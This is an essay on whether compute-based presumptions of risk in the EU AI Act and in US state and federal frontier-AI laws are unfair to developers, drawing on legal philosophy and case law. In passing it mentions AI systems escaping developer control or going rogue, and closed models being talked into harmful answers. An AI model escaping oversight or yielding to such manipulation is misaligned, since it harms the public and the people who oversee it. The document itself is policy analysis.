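# Whether Compute-Based Presumptions of Risk Are Unfair to AI Developers

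## Compute thresholds, legal presumptions and the duties now attached to them

A compute-based presumption of risk is a legal rule that singles out an AI model for regulation because of the amount of calculation used to train it. The European Union adopted such a rule in its AI Act of 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed statutes on "frontier" models (roughly, the largest general-purpose ones) that set their thresholds in the same unit, and members of Congress have proposed a federal counterpart. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must publish information about it, report serious incidents and often assess its risks, without any official first having to show that the model is dangerous.

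Critics object that it is unfair to make the developer of a harmless model write risk frameworks, pay auditors and report to officials merely because its training run was big. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an essay for the Center for Data Innovation, describes the result as "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. A stronger, moral objection is that the law treats size as guilt, since a developer that has harmed no one and broken no rule must still account for itself as though under suspicion. Defenders answer that crossing a threshold is not an accusation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article that makes the case for such thresholds, treats the threshold as a filter, a reason to look more closely. On this view, anyone who sets out to build an unusually powerful system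 should expect the public to ask what precautions they have taken.

### Training compute

Training a language model comes down to an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Engineers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total. The figure is an amount and not a speed; *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Chip makers also quote operations per second, which would be the speedometer reading, and the two units look so alike that even specialists slip. (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules from a Washington think tank, glosses FLOPs as operations "per second". The thresholds in these laws are all totals.)

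For language models there is a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each parameter and token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

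Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold of 10^25 and below California's threshold of 10^26, so the model is presumed to be a systemic-risk model under EU law but is not a frontier model under California law. With the same number of parameters, the developer would cross the European threshold at about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's at about 42 trillion.

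The formula is only an approximation, and it covers only the main training run. In designs where each token passes through just part of the model, only the active parameters count. Developers now do much more training after the main run, and the legal definitions include more of it than the usual estimates do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and published figures mostly cover only the final pre-training run. California's statute also counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company whose pre-training run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore become a frontier developer in California months later through reinforcement learning. New York and Illinois copied California's wording. The EU total is broader still, because it includes the computation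 a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

Legislators have practical reasons for liking training compute as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider can check it afterwards, and runs of this size cost so much that a threshold leaves out most small companies and university laboratories. California's statute directs the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, taking into account how early a developer can tell that it falls under them, how simple they are to apply and whether outsiders can verify the answer. How well compute tracks danger is contested.

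The American figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on returning to office. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a more demanding bill with its own compute threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

### How a presumption works

A presumption is a rule of proof that connects a fact that is easy to establish, the basic fact, with one that is hard to establish, the presumed fact. Once someone has proved the basic fact, the decision-maker must accept the presumed fact. The textbook example is a person who has been missing for seven years without word. The absence is the basic fact and death is the presumed fact, so nobody has to prove the death directly.

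A presumption changes the burden of proof, which includes both producing some evidence on a point and persuading the decision-maker of it. Legal systems differ in how much of this burden a given presumption shifts to the other side. The other side can defeat a rebuttable presumption with evidence, as when a missing person who is presumed dead appears in court. No evidence can defeat a conclusive presumption. Describing it in terms of proof is therefore something of a fiction, because a rule that every A counts as a B, whatever the evidence, is a rule about As.

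Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the basic fact is cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP, and the presumed fact is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Such a model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) takes on the duties in Article 55. Under Article 52, a provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but the provider bears the burden of showing this.

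The Act presumes that a model above the compute threshold has a certain capability. This presumption does not imply that the provider was careless or that the model has hurt anyone. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on other criteria.

The American statutes do not presume any fact about a model. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data and many possible uses) trained using more than 10^26 operations. The duties follow from this definition and do not depend on the model being dangerous. The statute separately defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in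 a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control. Large developers' safety frameworks must describe how they assess "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", an assessment that would be unnecessary if the law already presumed the risk.

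"Rule of scope" seems a better description of this than "conclusive presumption of danger", though one could use the latter because a developer cannot get its model out by proving it safe. A fire code can require sprinklers in every building above a certain height without presuming that those buildings are on fire or that their owners are careless. New York's exemptions support this reading. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which gave the state's RAISE Act its present form, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A model would be no safer because a university developed it, so the exemption makes sense as a decision about whom to regulate but little sense as a finding about danger.

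This complicates the fairness objection. The European rule presumes something about the particular model that may be false, but the provider can contest it. Because the American rules make no such presumption, developers have nothing to contest and therefore no way to escape the duties.

SB 53 shifts a burden of proof onto developers in one place, the protections for certain safety employees who report dangers or violations. If such an employee sues and shows, on the balance of probabilities, that the report contributed to a dismissal or other reprisal, the developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This shift has nothing to do with the size of a harmful capability, and it comes only after the employee has produced evidence about something the developer did.

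### Duty, penalty, liability and culpability

Much of the heated disagreement comes from conflating duties, penalties, liability for harm and culpability. A duty is a requirement to do something, and a penalty is what the state may impose on someone who fails to do it. Liability for harm is an obligation to compensate people for injury or loss. Culpability is blameworthiness for a wrongful act or a lack of due care. These often occur together, as when a drunk driver breaches a duty, deserves blame, pays a fine and owes damages. But a person can have a duty without being at fault, as with the duty to file a tax return.

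Crossing a compute threshold by itself creates only duties, though in New York and Illinois it can also cost money, because large developers there must pay a share of what the state spends on administering the law. This fee funds supervision, and even a developer with a perfect record pays it.

Penalties apply only after a breach. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, from a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates) that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own published safety framework. The Attorney General must bring a civil action to recover the penalty, so the state has to prove the breach in court. A smaller company that trains a model past 10^26 FLOP also has duties under the chapter but faces no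 civil penalty under it for neglecting them.

None of the three state statutes gives the victims of an AI accident a new claim. New York's expressly creates no private right of action and preserves a large developer's freedom to argue that someone or something else caused the harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that one chamber sent to the other, also rules out private suits. Existing law remains in place alongside these statutes. The federal draft would also preserve common-law remedies such as product liability claims, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors. An injured person therefore sues under ordinary tort law, where the compute threshold has no official role. However, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that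 courts could treat a model's training compute as an indicator of whether harm was foreseeable, which bears on fault. If they did, a threshold written for reporting would begin to affect who pays after an accident, and critics would have a more serious complaint than the paperwork it requires.

Both laws consider a developer's fault only after the duties have attached, if at all. Under Article 101 of the EU Act, the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and the compute presumption establishes neither intent nor negligence. In California, a false statement about catastrophic risk is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The text mentions no state of mind for a missing document, so a large developer could in principle pay a penalty for an honest oversight. That may be harsh, but the harshness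 comes from the penalty clause rather than the compute threshold.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

The table covers the EU Act, the three state statutes and the Great American AI Act, which is the federal discussion draft. The duties listed for Illinois come from the enacted text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The federal entry relies on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with the state laws. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million throughout.

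| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Can a developer show that its model is harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | 10^25 FLOP; no revenue test | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Yes, exceptionally; the provider bears the burden |
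| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | All: a transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Large: also publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments, including for internal use | $1 million per violation, large developers only | State Attorney General | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 (in force from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also file an ownership disclosure every two years and pay a share of running costs | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure | State Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosures | No |
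| Illinois SB 315 (in force from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | As New York, with yearly disclosures. Large: framework and annual independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | State Attorney General; the emergency management agency for disclosures | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $50 million | Much as California. Large: also an independent assessment every six months | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | Federal and state attorneys general | No such route in Future of Privacy Forum's account |

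In the American states, crossing the compute threshold alone triggers few duties. A developer below the revenue threshold must publish a report giving its website, contact details, the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on them. A company that already publishes this information in a model card has met this requirement. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and in California and Illinois it may not retaliate against safety staff who speak up. These duties do not seem a heavy burden for a firm that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

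SB 53's more demanding duties depend on a developer's revenue, which is not a measure of danger. The statute's stated aim for this category is to reach "well-resourced frontier developers". Critics who say the law burdens companies for being large could therefore mean large training runs or large revenues. The statute covers models with large training runs because of what such models might be able to do, and it gives the heavier duties to companies with large revenues because they can pay for the work. The EU Act's threshold has no revenue test, so a start-up that trained the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from the earlier example would face all of Article 55. The same start-up would owe nothing in California.

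State laws mostly require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Each framework must address ten topics, including cybersecurity for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the use of outside assessors, and risks from models that the company uses only internally. The statutes do not set an acceptable level of risk or forbid the release of a model that exceeds one. New York's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that disclosure was uneven and insufficient. CSIS similarly finds that bills mirroring industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. Even the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point. For the established laboratories,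 the main change is that they can now be penalised for breaking a published promise. A $1 million penalty would be 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large.

Two of the rules require more than disclosure. The EU Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, not just describe how they think about them. Among the states with frontier laws, only Illinois requires annual outside audits. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and cannot be paid a fee that depends on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules. The federal draft would have gone further by having federally licensed assessors judge whether the developer's precautions against catastrophic risk were *adequate*, so a developer could have failed even after filing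 every document on time.

Under the state laws, a developer's finding that its model poses no catastrophic risk goes into the transparency report but does not change the developer's obligations for the next year. A developer cannot comply by proving that its model is harmless, but it may instead meet a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. This option covers only incident reporting in California and New York, and the whole act in Illinois.

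The penalties are harder to compare than they appear in the table. A 30-day breach could cost $30 million under the federal draft. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft may still be more lenient than the state laws, because those laws do not clearly limit how many violations an attorney general could charge for a single day. No court has yet settled how many can be charged.

In July 2026 the draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced its frontier-model part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the $50 million revenue floor, so compute alone would again make a company a frontier developer. According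 to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the higher tiers would depend on what a company and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months, not on revenue.

A spending test has the advantage of exempting a retailer with huge sales and one modest AI project while covering a laboratory that spends billions before it earns much. But the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts spending on security and evaluation as well as on training, so a developer that hired more people to test its models for dangerous capabilities would move closer to the threshold for the heavier duties.

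## Whether a duty imposed before any harm is a form of blame

The complaint that compute thresholds treat size as guilt is easier to assess as a list of steps:

1. A law that singles out a developer for special duties expresses a judgment that the developer has done wrong.
2. Training a very large model is not wrong in itself.
3. It is unjust to pass judgment on people for wrongs they have not committed.
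4. Therefore it is unjust to single out developers for special duties because they have trained very large models.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the rule against condemning the innocent is about as secure as any moral principle. The doubtful premise is the one that links special duties to a judgment of wrongdoing. The claim that a large training run is innocent in itself seems much more secure, though it needs some qualification if, as some philosophers think, exposing people to a risk can wrong them even when no harm results.

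### Duties, answers and blame

Regulators impose special duties on many businesses without accusing them of anything. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in an open letter defending California's SB 1047, points out that drug, aviation and car companies must all evaluate their products' safety against set standards. A food inspector can inspect a sandwich shop without suspecting the owner of harming anyone.

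A critic could reply that inspectors visit every sandwich shop, while a compute threshold applies to only a handful of companies, and this does affect how the rule feels. If a statute imposed duties only on one named company, people would naturally infer that the company had done something wrong. They have much less reason to infer this from a threshold that any company can cross and every company knows about in advance.

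Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", for which the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses in the 1960s. Role-responsibility comes with a position or task, so a ship's captain is responsible for the passengers' safety from the moment the ship sails. Causal responsibility means having brought something about, which a storm can do as well as a captain. Liability-responsibility means being open to punishment, blame or a claim for compensation. Capacity-responsibility is the ability to understand and control one's own conduct, which a seriously ill captain might lack. A developer that must publish a safety framework has role-responsibility, like a captain who must hold a lifeboat drill before leaving harbour. Requiring the drill does not imply that the captain has caused any harm. Anyone who objects that the developer's duty is a form of blame needs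 a reason to infer liability-responsibility from role-responsibility, and the size of the training run is not such a reason.

Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, distinguishes between answerability and liability. His *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of a man who admits to driving into his neighbour's parked car. The neighbour can demand an explanation without yet blaming him. The man may have swerved to avoid a small boy, or his steering may have failed although he had maintained the car conscientiously. If he was not paying attention, or swerved to avoid a snail, the neighbour can fairly blame him. He was answerable from the start, but he becomes liable to blame only if his explanation is inadequate.

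This seems to help defenders of compute thresholds, who can say that developers are only required to answer. But Duff also thinks that holding someone answerable creates a presumption of blame, which lasts until the person gives a good enough explanation, and critics can use this. If filing a safety framework were answering in this sense, a developer would be presumed at fault until its filing explained enough.

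In Duff's example, the neighbour must answer for something that has already gone wrong, the damage to a car, whereas a developer that publishes a safety framework is describing the precautions it intends to take. That developer is more like a driver who has to show that the car has passed its annual inspection. Incident reports are closer to Duff's case, because a developer that must tell officials about a critical safety incident does have something untoward to explain. But the incident is the reason an explanation is required, and the compute threshold only determines which companies have to report such incidents.

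Tony Honoré, who wrote with Hart on causation, separated responsibility from fault more radically. In *Responsibility and Fault*, Honoré (2002) defends a theory of "outcome responsibility", which holds that a person is responsible for an outcome simply by having intervened in the world. This doesn't settle whether the person is to blame or legally liable. People who act take on certain risks, so responsibility can be a matter of luck. On this view, a careful developer whose model did harm would be responsible for the harm without being at fault.

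This theory is a useful answer to anyone who thinks that "responsible" has to mean "guilty", but it does less to justify duties that begin before any harm, because there is no outcome yet to be responsible for. It also implies, as the Columbia Journal of European Law's *Book Review Responsibility and Fault* observes, that people always bear responsibility for what they do, since they are always intervening in the world by action or omission. A principle that applies to everyone cannot explain why a few AI companies should have duties that others lack, so that explanation has to come from the risk.

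### The "systemic risk" label and penalties without harm

The critics have a better case about labels. The Commission publishes a list of the models that the EU Act classes as having "systemic risk". A customer or an insurer could easily take this for a finding that the model is dangerous, and perhaps that the company is reckless. The legal presumption is only that the model has advanced capabilities, which a company might want to advertise, but most people who see the label will not have read the definition. The stigma seems to come from the name rather than the duties, since the EU could reduce it by choosing a duller name, such as "tier two model", without changing any duties.

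Penalties are a harder case because California can penalise a large developer for failing to publish a document, even if its model has never hurt anyone. The penalty is for the failure to publish, just as a driver can be fined for having no insurance without having crashed. But it could also apply to a developer that failed to publish through an honest oversight.

Duff describes two familiar arguments for requiring fault before punishment, and they give different results here. One, which he traces to Hart, is that the state should use coercion only against people who had the ability and a fair opportunity to avoid it. A large developer has both, since it can put the required report on its website. The other argument is that a criminal conviction condemns a person as a wrongdoer, which is unjust if the person was not at fault. This applies to a civil penalty only to the extent that the penalty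 also condemns, and in most cases the penalty is probably closer to a charge for filing a tax return late than to a conviction. But an attorney general would be condemning a company unfairly by announcing that it had "endangered the public" when it had only missed a deadline.

### Ng's argument and the duties of toolmakers

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, objects to holding the builders of a general technology responsible for what other people do with it. His *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* distinguishes between technologies, such as the electric motor, and their applications, such as blenders, electric cars and guided bombs. Ng argues that regulators can work out what they want from a blender and what could go wrong with it, but cannot sensibly do the same for motors in general. He compares regulating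 models by training compute to regulating motors by horsepower. He grants that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but says either could run the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory.

Ng made this argument against SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed after a fight that Kohler and Klaus (2024) say exposed rifts among AI researchers and technology companies. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to his readers, Ng complained that the bill could make a developer liable if someone used its model to cause, for instance, $500 million in damage. If motor manufacturers were liable for every harmful use of a motor, they would either shut down or make motors too small to be useful. Nobody knows how to build a model that people cannot misuse. Users can remove an open model's safety training by training it further, and they can talk closed models into giving harmful answers.

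This is a good argument against requiring developers to guarantee that nobody will misuse a model. They cannot do that, and punishing them for failing would be unfair, as the objection says. The argument is weaker against a duty of care, which makers of general tools already have in some circumstances when they can foresee misuse. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law-review article, that the common law of torts governs new technologies automatically, before any legislature has addressed them. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, which makes people liable for carelessness, as the main basis for AI developers' liability, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. This partly addresses Ng's concern that the good uses of AI vastly outnumber the bad ones.

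The enacted state laws require less than Ng feared, since they do not make a developer pay for the damage if someone uses its model to help build a weapon.

The comparison with motors has also become less convincing as models have improved. A motor can't do much harm until somebody builds it into something. Ramakrishnan describes foundation models that increasingly act as agents, forming and carrying out complex plans. Ramakrishnan also quotes Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Such a model seems to raise a safety question before anyone builds an application with it. How much harm it does will still depend on who has access and what safeguards are in place, so Ng is right that examining the model alone cannot settle whether it is safe, but doing so can show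 that there is a risk to manage.

Ng's own proposals are hard to reconcile with the idea that special duties express blame. He approves of American workplace-safety law placing stricter requirements on large employers than on small ones. He also wants more transparency from companies whose products reach many users, partly because a company may not know what harm it is causing. These duties would apply to companies because of their size, before anyone had proved that they had caused harm. Ng seriously disagrees with the legislatures about which kind of size the law should use to pick companies, but he does not seem to think that picking them is an insult.

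There is also a reason to impose duties early that doesn't involve suspicion of developers. If developers face legal action only after harm, one that investigates its model and records the dangers creates evidence for people who may later sue it. Ramakrishnan argues that tort liability can therefore discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks when society depends on them to do so. The article concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work in advance.

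### Whether creating a risk wrongs anyone

Most people would say that a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong, but it is hard to explain why, since nobody is worse off. In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) argues that exposing other people to risk needs a justification because it affects their autonomy, which depends on having enough acceptable options. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes a safe route away from the people who might have walked there, even if none of them ever goes there or hears about the trap.

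If this is right, a developer could wrong the public by training a dangerous model and keeping it on a badly secured server, even if no one ever stole it. That would qualify the claim that a large training run is innocent in itself. But Oberdiek does not think that every risk reduces autonomy. A trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who lives and works in a city. A securely confined model may be like that trap, though how secure the confinement is will often be in dispute.

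Other philosophers doubt the account. A review in the law journal Jotwell objects that risk "limits" people's options only metaphorically, because a one-in-a-million chance of injury doesn't close a path the way a trap does. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, a reply to Oberdiek's later book, argues that risks don't harm anyone if, as he holds, how risky an action is depends on the evidence a reasonable person would use.

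That dispute affects whether a developer whose model turns out to be harmless ever put anyone at risk. The developer did not if risk depends on what the model can really do, but may well have if it depends on the evidence available when training began, because nobody could yet tell what the model would be able to do. It seems odd to say that people lost a safe option merely because of what someone else did not know. But even if the risk by itself harmed nobody, a duty to take precautions can rest on the evidence, since that is all anyone has when deciding on them.

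Almost everything people do creates some risk for others, so an absolute right not to be put at risk would forbid even driving to the shops. This is called the problem of paralysis. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions. The first is to hold that a risk violates someone's rights only above a certain threshold, and the second is to give up the idea that rights are absolute. Even under the first, crossing a compute threshold does not show that a developer has violated anyone's rights, because the threshold measures arithmetic operations rather than the probability or severity of an injury.

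The size of the risk also matters. Ng roughly estimates the probability of one scenario, in which an AI system wipes out humanity within a century. He puts the chance that a leading system goes rogue in the relevant way at 0.1 per cent, the chance that other AI systems fail to detect or stop it at 1 per cent, and the chance that it gains the means to kill everyone at 1 per cent. Multiplying these gives one in ten million. He presents the figures as an illustration and admits that the assumptions are debatable. Even if they were right, they would not settle much about the statutes, because California's definition of catastrophic risk covers disasters far smaller than extinction, so a developer who agreed with Ng about extinction could still have a lot to explain about the risk of cyberattacks.

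Defenders of the thresholds should probably not claim that training a large model wrongs people. That claim would give them a reply to the objection, but it would also make the duties a response to wrongdoing, which defenders deny they are. They need only the more modest claim that exposing others to a possibly serious risk calls for a justification, and a company that owes the public a justification may have a perfectly good one.

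### Innocent until proven guilty

Critics can also appeal to the presumption of innocence. The European Convention on Human Rights grants it to "everyone charged with a criminal offence". The prosecution must prove its case, and the accused gets the benefit of the doubt. The protection is this strong because a conviction brings public condemnation and perhaps prison. For similar reasons, advanced legal systems generally do not punish people for serious crimes if they were unconscious or mistaken about the relevant facts, as Hart points out in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*.

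A developer filing a transparency report is not being charged with an offence or put on trial. If the presumption of innocence ruled out every duty imposed before danger is proven, it would also rule out driving tests and the approval of new medicines.

Even in criminal cases, the principle allows some presumptions. The leading decision is the European Court of Human Rights' *Salabiaku v. France* (1988). In July 1979, Amosi Salabiaku, a Zairean man living in Paris, went to Roissy airport to collect a parcel of food from home. When he could not find it, an airline official showed him a padlocked trunk with no name on it and suggested he leave it alone because it might contain prohibited goods. He took it anyway and walked through the customs channel for people with nothing to declare. Customs officers found 10 kilograms of cannabis under a false bottom. Two days later, a parcel of food bearing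 his name turned up in Brussels.

A trial court convicted him of importing drugs and of smuggling. The appeal court gave him the benefit of the doubt on the drugs charge, since he might have thought the trunk was his. But it upheld the smuggling conviction and a fine of 100,000 francs, because the French Customs Code deemed anyone in possession of smuggled goods liable for the offence. His only defence was to prove *force majeure*, an event he could neither have foreseen nor prevented.

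The French government defended this rule much as others defend compute thresholds. It said that the Code presumed liability and not guilt, and that people caught with the goods merely had to "answer for it before the courts". The European Court of Human Rights was not persuaded. The French courts had started from accountability and ended by finding the man guilty, which showed "the very relative nature of such a distinction". A rule that can lead to a conviction can still harm people, even if it is described as only making them answerable.

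Nevertheless, the Court ruled unanimously against Salabiaku. It held that presumptions exist in every legal system, and that states must keep those in criminal law "within reasonable limits" that reflect what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The French judges had stayed within those limits because they weighed the evidence, including the official's warning, and did not apply the presumption automatically.

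The Convention does not bind American states, but it is relevant to the EU Act. A provider facing a very large fine could argue that the fine is criminal in substance and that the presumption of innocence should apply. This argument would probably not defeat the compute presumption, because the provider would have more ways to defend itself than Salabiaku had. It can contest the classification of its model, and the Commission can fine it only for an intentional or negligent infringement.

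In the same judgment, the European Court of Human Rights said that states may, under certain conditions, punish "a simple or objective fact as such", without proof of intent or negligence. A legislature might therefore, in principle, avoid the limits on presuming danger by making the large training run itself the offence, though that would hardly be fairer to the developer.

### Where a compute threshold would become blame

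British drug law illustrates the difference between strict liability and strict answerability. Under a 1964 Act, a man who reasonably believed he was carrying baking powder was guilty of possession if the powder was a prohibited drug. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 added a defence for people who could prove they neither knew nor suspected, nor had reason to suspect, that they had a controlled drug. Duff considers the older rule unjust because it made liability strict. The newer rule makes only answerability strict, since the accused has to explain himself once the prosecution has proved possession. Duff finds this easier to defend because people ordinarily have to explain even the damage they cause by accident, though he accepts that a criminal court is a very different setting. Duff (2024) later allows, in *Strict Liability and Strict Responsibility*, that such rules can be just when it is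 reasonable to make the defendant disprove fault.

Suppose a legislature made it a crime to release a dangerous model, and treated every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as dangerous. A developer that released a harmless model above that threshold would be convicted because of the amount of compute it had used. It would be worse off than the man in the 1964 example, who did have the drug. Allowing developers to defend themselves by proving their models safe would improve the law, but not by much if the proof had to cover everything a general-purpose model might ever do.

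The first draft of California's SB 1047 came closer to assigning blame than the state's present law, SB 53, does, at least on one hostile reading. According to *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, the draft let developers avoid its heavier duties by certifying, before training, that a model would not be extremely dangerous. A false certificate could expose them to perjury charges, though perjury normally requires a statement that the speaker does not believe, which would exclude an honest forecast that turned out wrong. ITIF also thought that the state could "seemingly" hold developers liable for a felony if other people later used a model in harmful ways that the developers had not been able to predict. A law with that effect would have punished developers who had taken every reasonable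 precaution. SB 53 relies on civil penalties for developers' own breaches.

A civil court could also turn a presumption of risk into blame. A judge who inferred from the size of a training run alone that the developer had been careless would be finding fault without evidence of what the developer had done or failed to do.

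## How well training compute identifies dangerous models, and who bears the errors

If developers owe special duties because of the risk they create, the fairness of a compute threshold depends on how often large training runs produce dangerous models. An over-inclusive threshold makes developers of harmless models pay for unnecessary precautions, while an under-inclusive one exempts some developers of dangerous models and leaves the harm to fall on strangers who may never have heard of those models.

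### Why compute became the measure

Early estimates of training compute are useful only if compute is related to danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains the connection in stages. Researchers have found "scaling laws": as developers spend more compute on a given kind of model, its errors in predicting text fall at a regular rate. Models that make fewer of these errors tend to do better at tasks people care about, such as writing code. A model that writes better code can also write better malicious code, and more people will come to depend on it. The connection weakens at each stage, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a crude proxy" for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

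Supporters of compute thresholds still prefer compute to the alternatives, because nobody can count a model's users before its release or test its abilities before training it. A compute threshold is also hard to game. A developer that stays below it by using less compute will usually end up with a weaker model, which is an acceptable result for the regulator.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, sometimes estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is a fairly close match, since the largest of those models had used about fifty times as much compute as the smallest, but a factor of two is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European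 threshold, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, above the threshold.

### Where the measure goes wrong

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years' time, below both the European and the American thresholds. There is a small real example in Epoch's data. The start-up Inflection reported using 10^25 FLOP for its model Inflection-2, then said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40 per cent of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. On Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24, yet the newer model did better on a range of tests. (Epoch lists it at 10^25 anyway, reasoning that the better model must have used at least as much compute as its predecessor. Efficiency gains make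 that kind of reasoning unsafe.)

Distillation can have a similar effect. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with far less training. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that models running on consumer hardware can now have abilities that once needed a data centre.

The biggest change since 2024 is in inference, the computation a model does when people use it. A reasoning model takes more of it because it works through a problem at length before answering, and a developer can also have a model attempt the same problem many times and keep the best attempt. Ansari finds that the existing thresholds ignore inference. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that can deliberate. Those figures are illustrative,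 not measured, but Epoch considers the problem serious enough that it would not estimate the compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 from their test scores.

Ansari calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". It is false if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but a threshold needs only a reasonable correlation, and Ansari accepts that compute is still useful for deciding which models to look at.

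In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much. Later training has since grown, so the broader totals in the European and Californian laws now look like the better choice.

Large models can also be fairly harmless in the ways that worry legislators most. Epoch thinks that the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. A video generator could be useful to a fraudster, but it is unlikely to help anyone design a pathogen. A specialised biology model is a more obvious worry, but Epoch found none trained with that much compute. President Biden's executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, whereas the state laws cover only models trained on broad data.

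The European presumption also becomes less accurate over time, because it presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones. GPT-4, which Epoch estimates was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, did in 2023. A new model with GPT-4's abilities would be far behind the most advanced models in 2026, but the presumption would still apply if its developer had used as much compute as OpenAI did.

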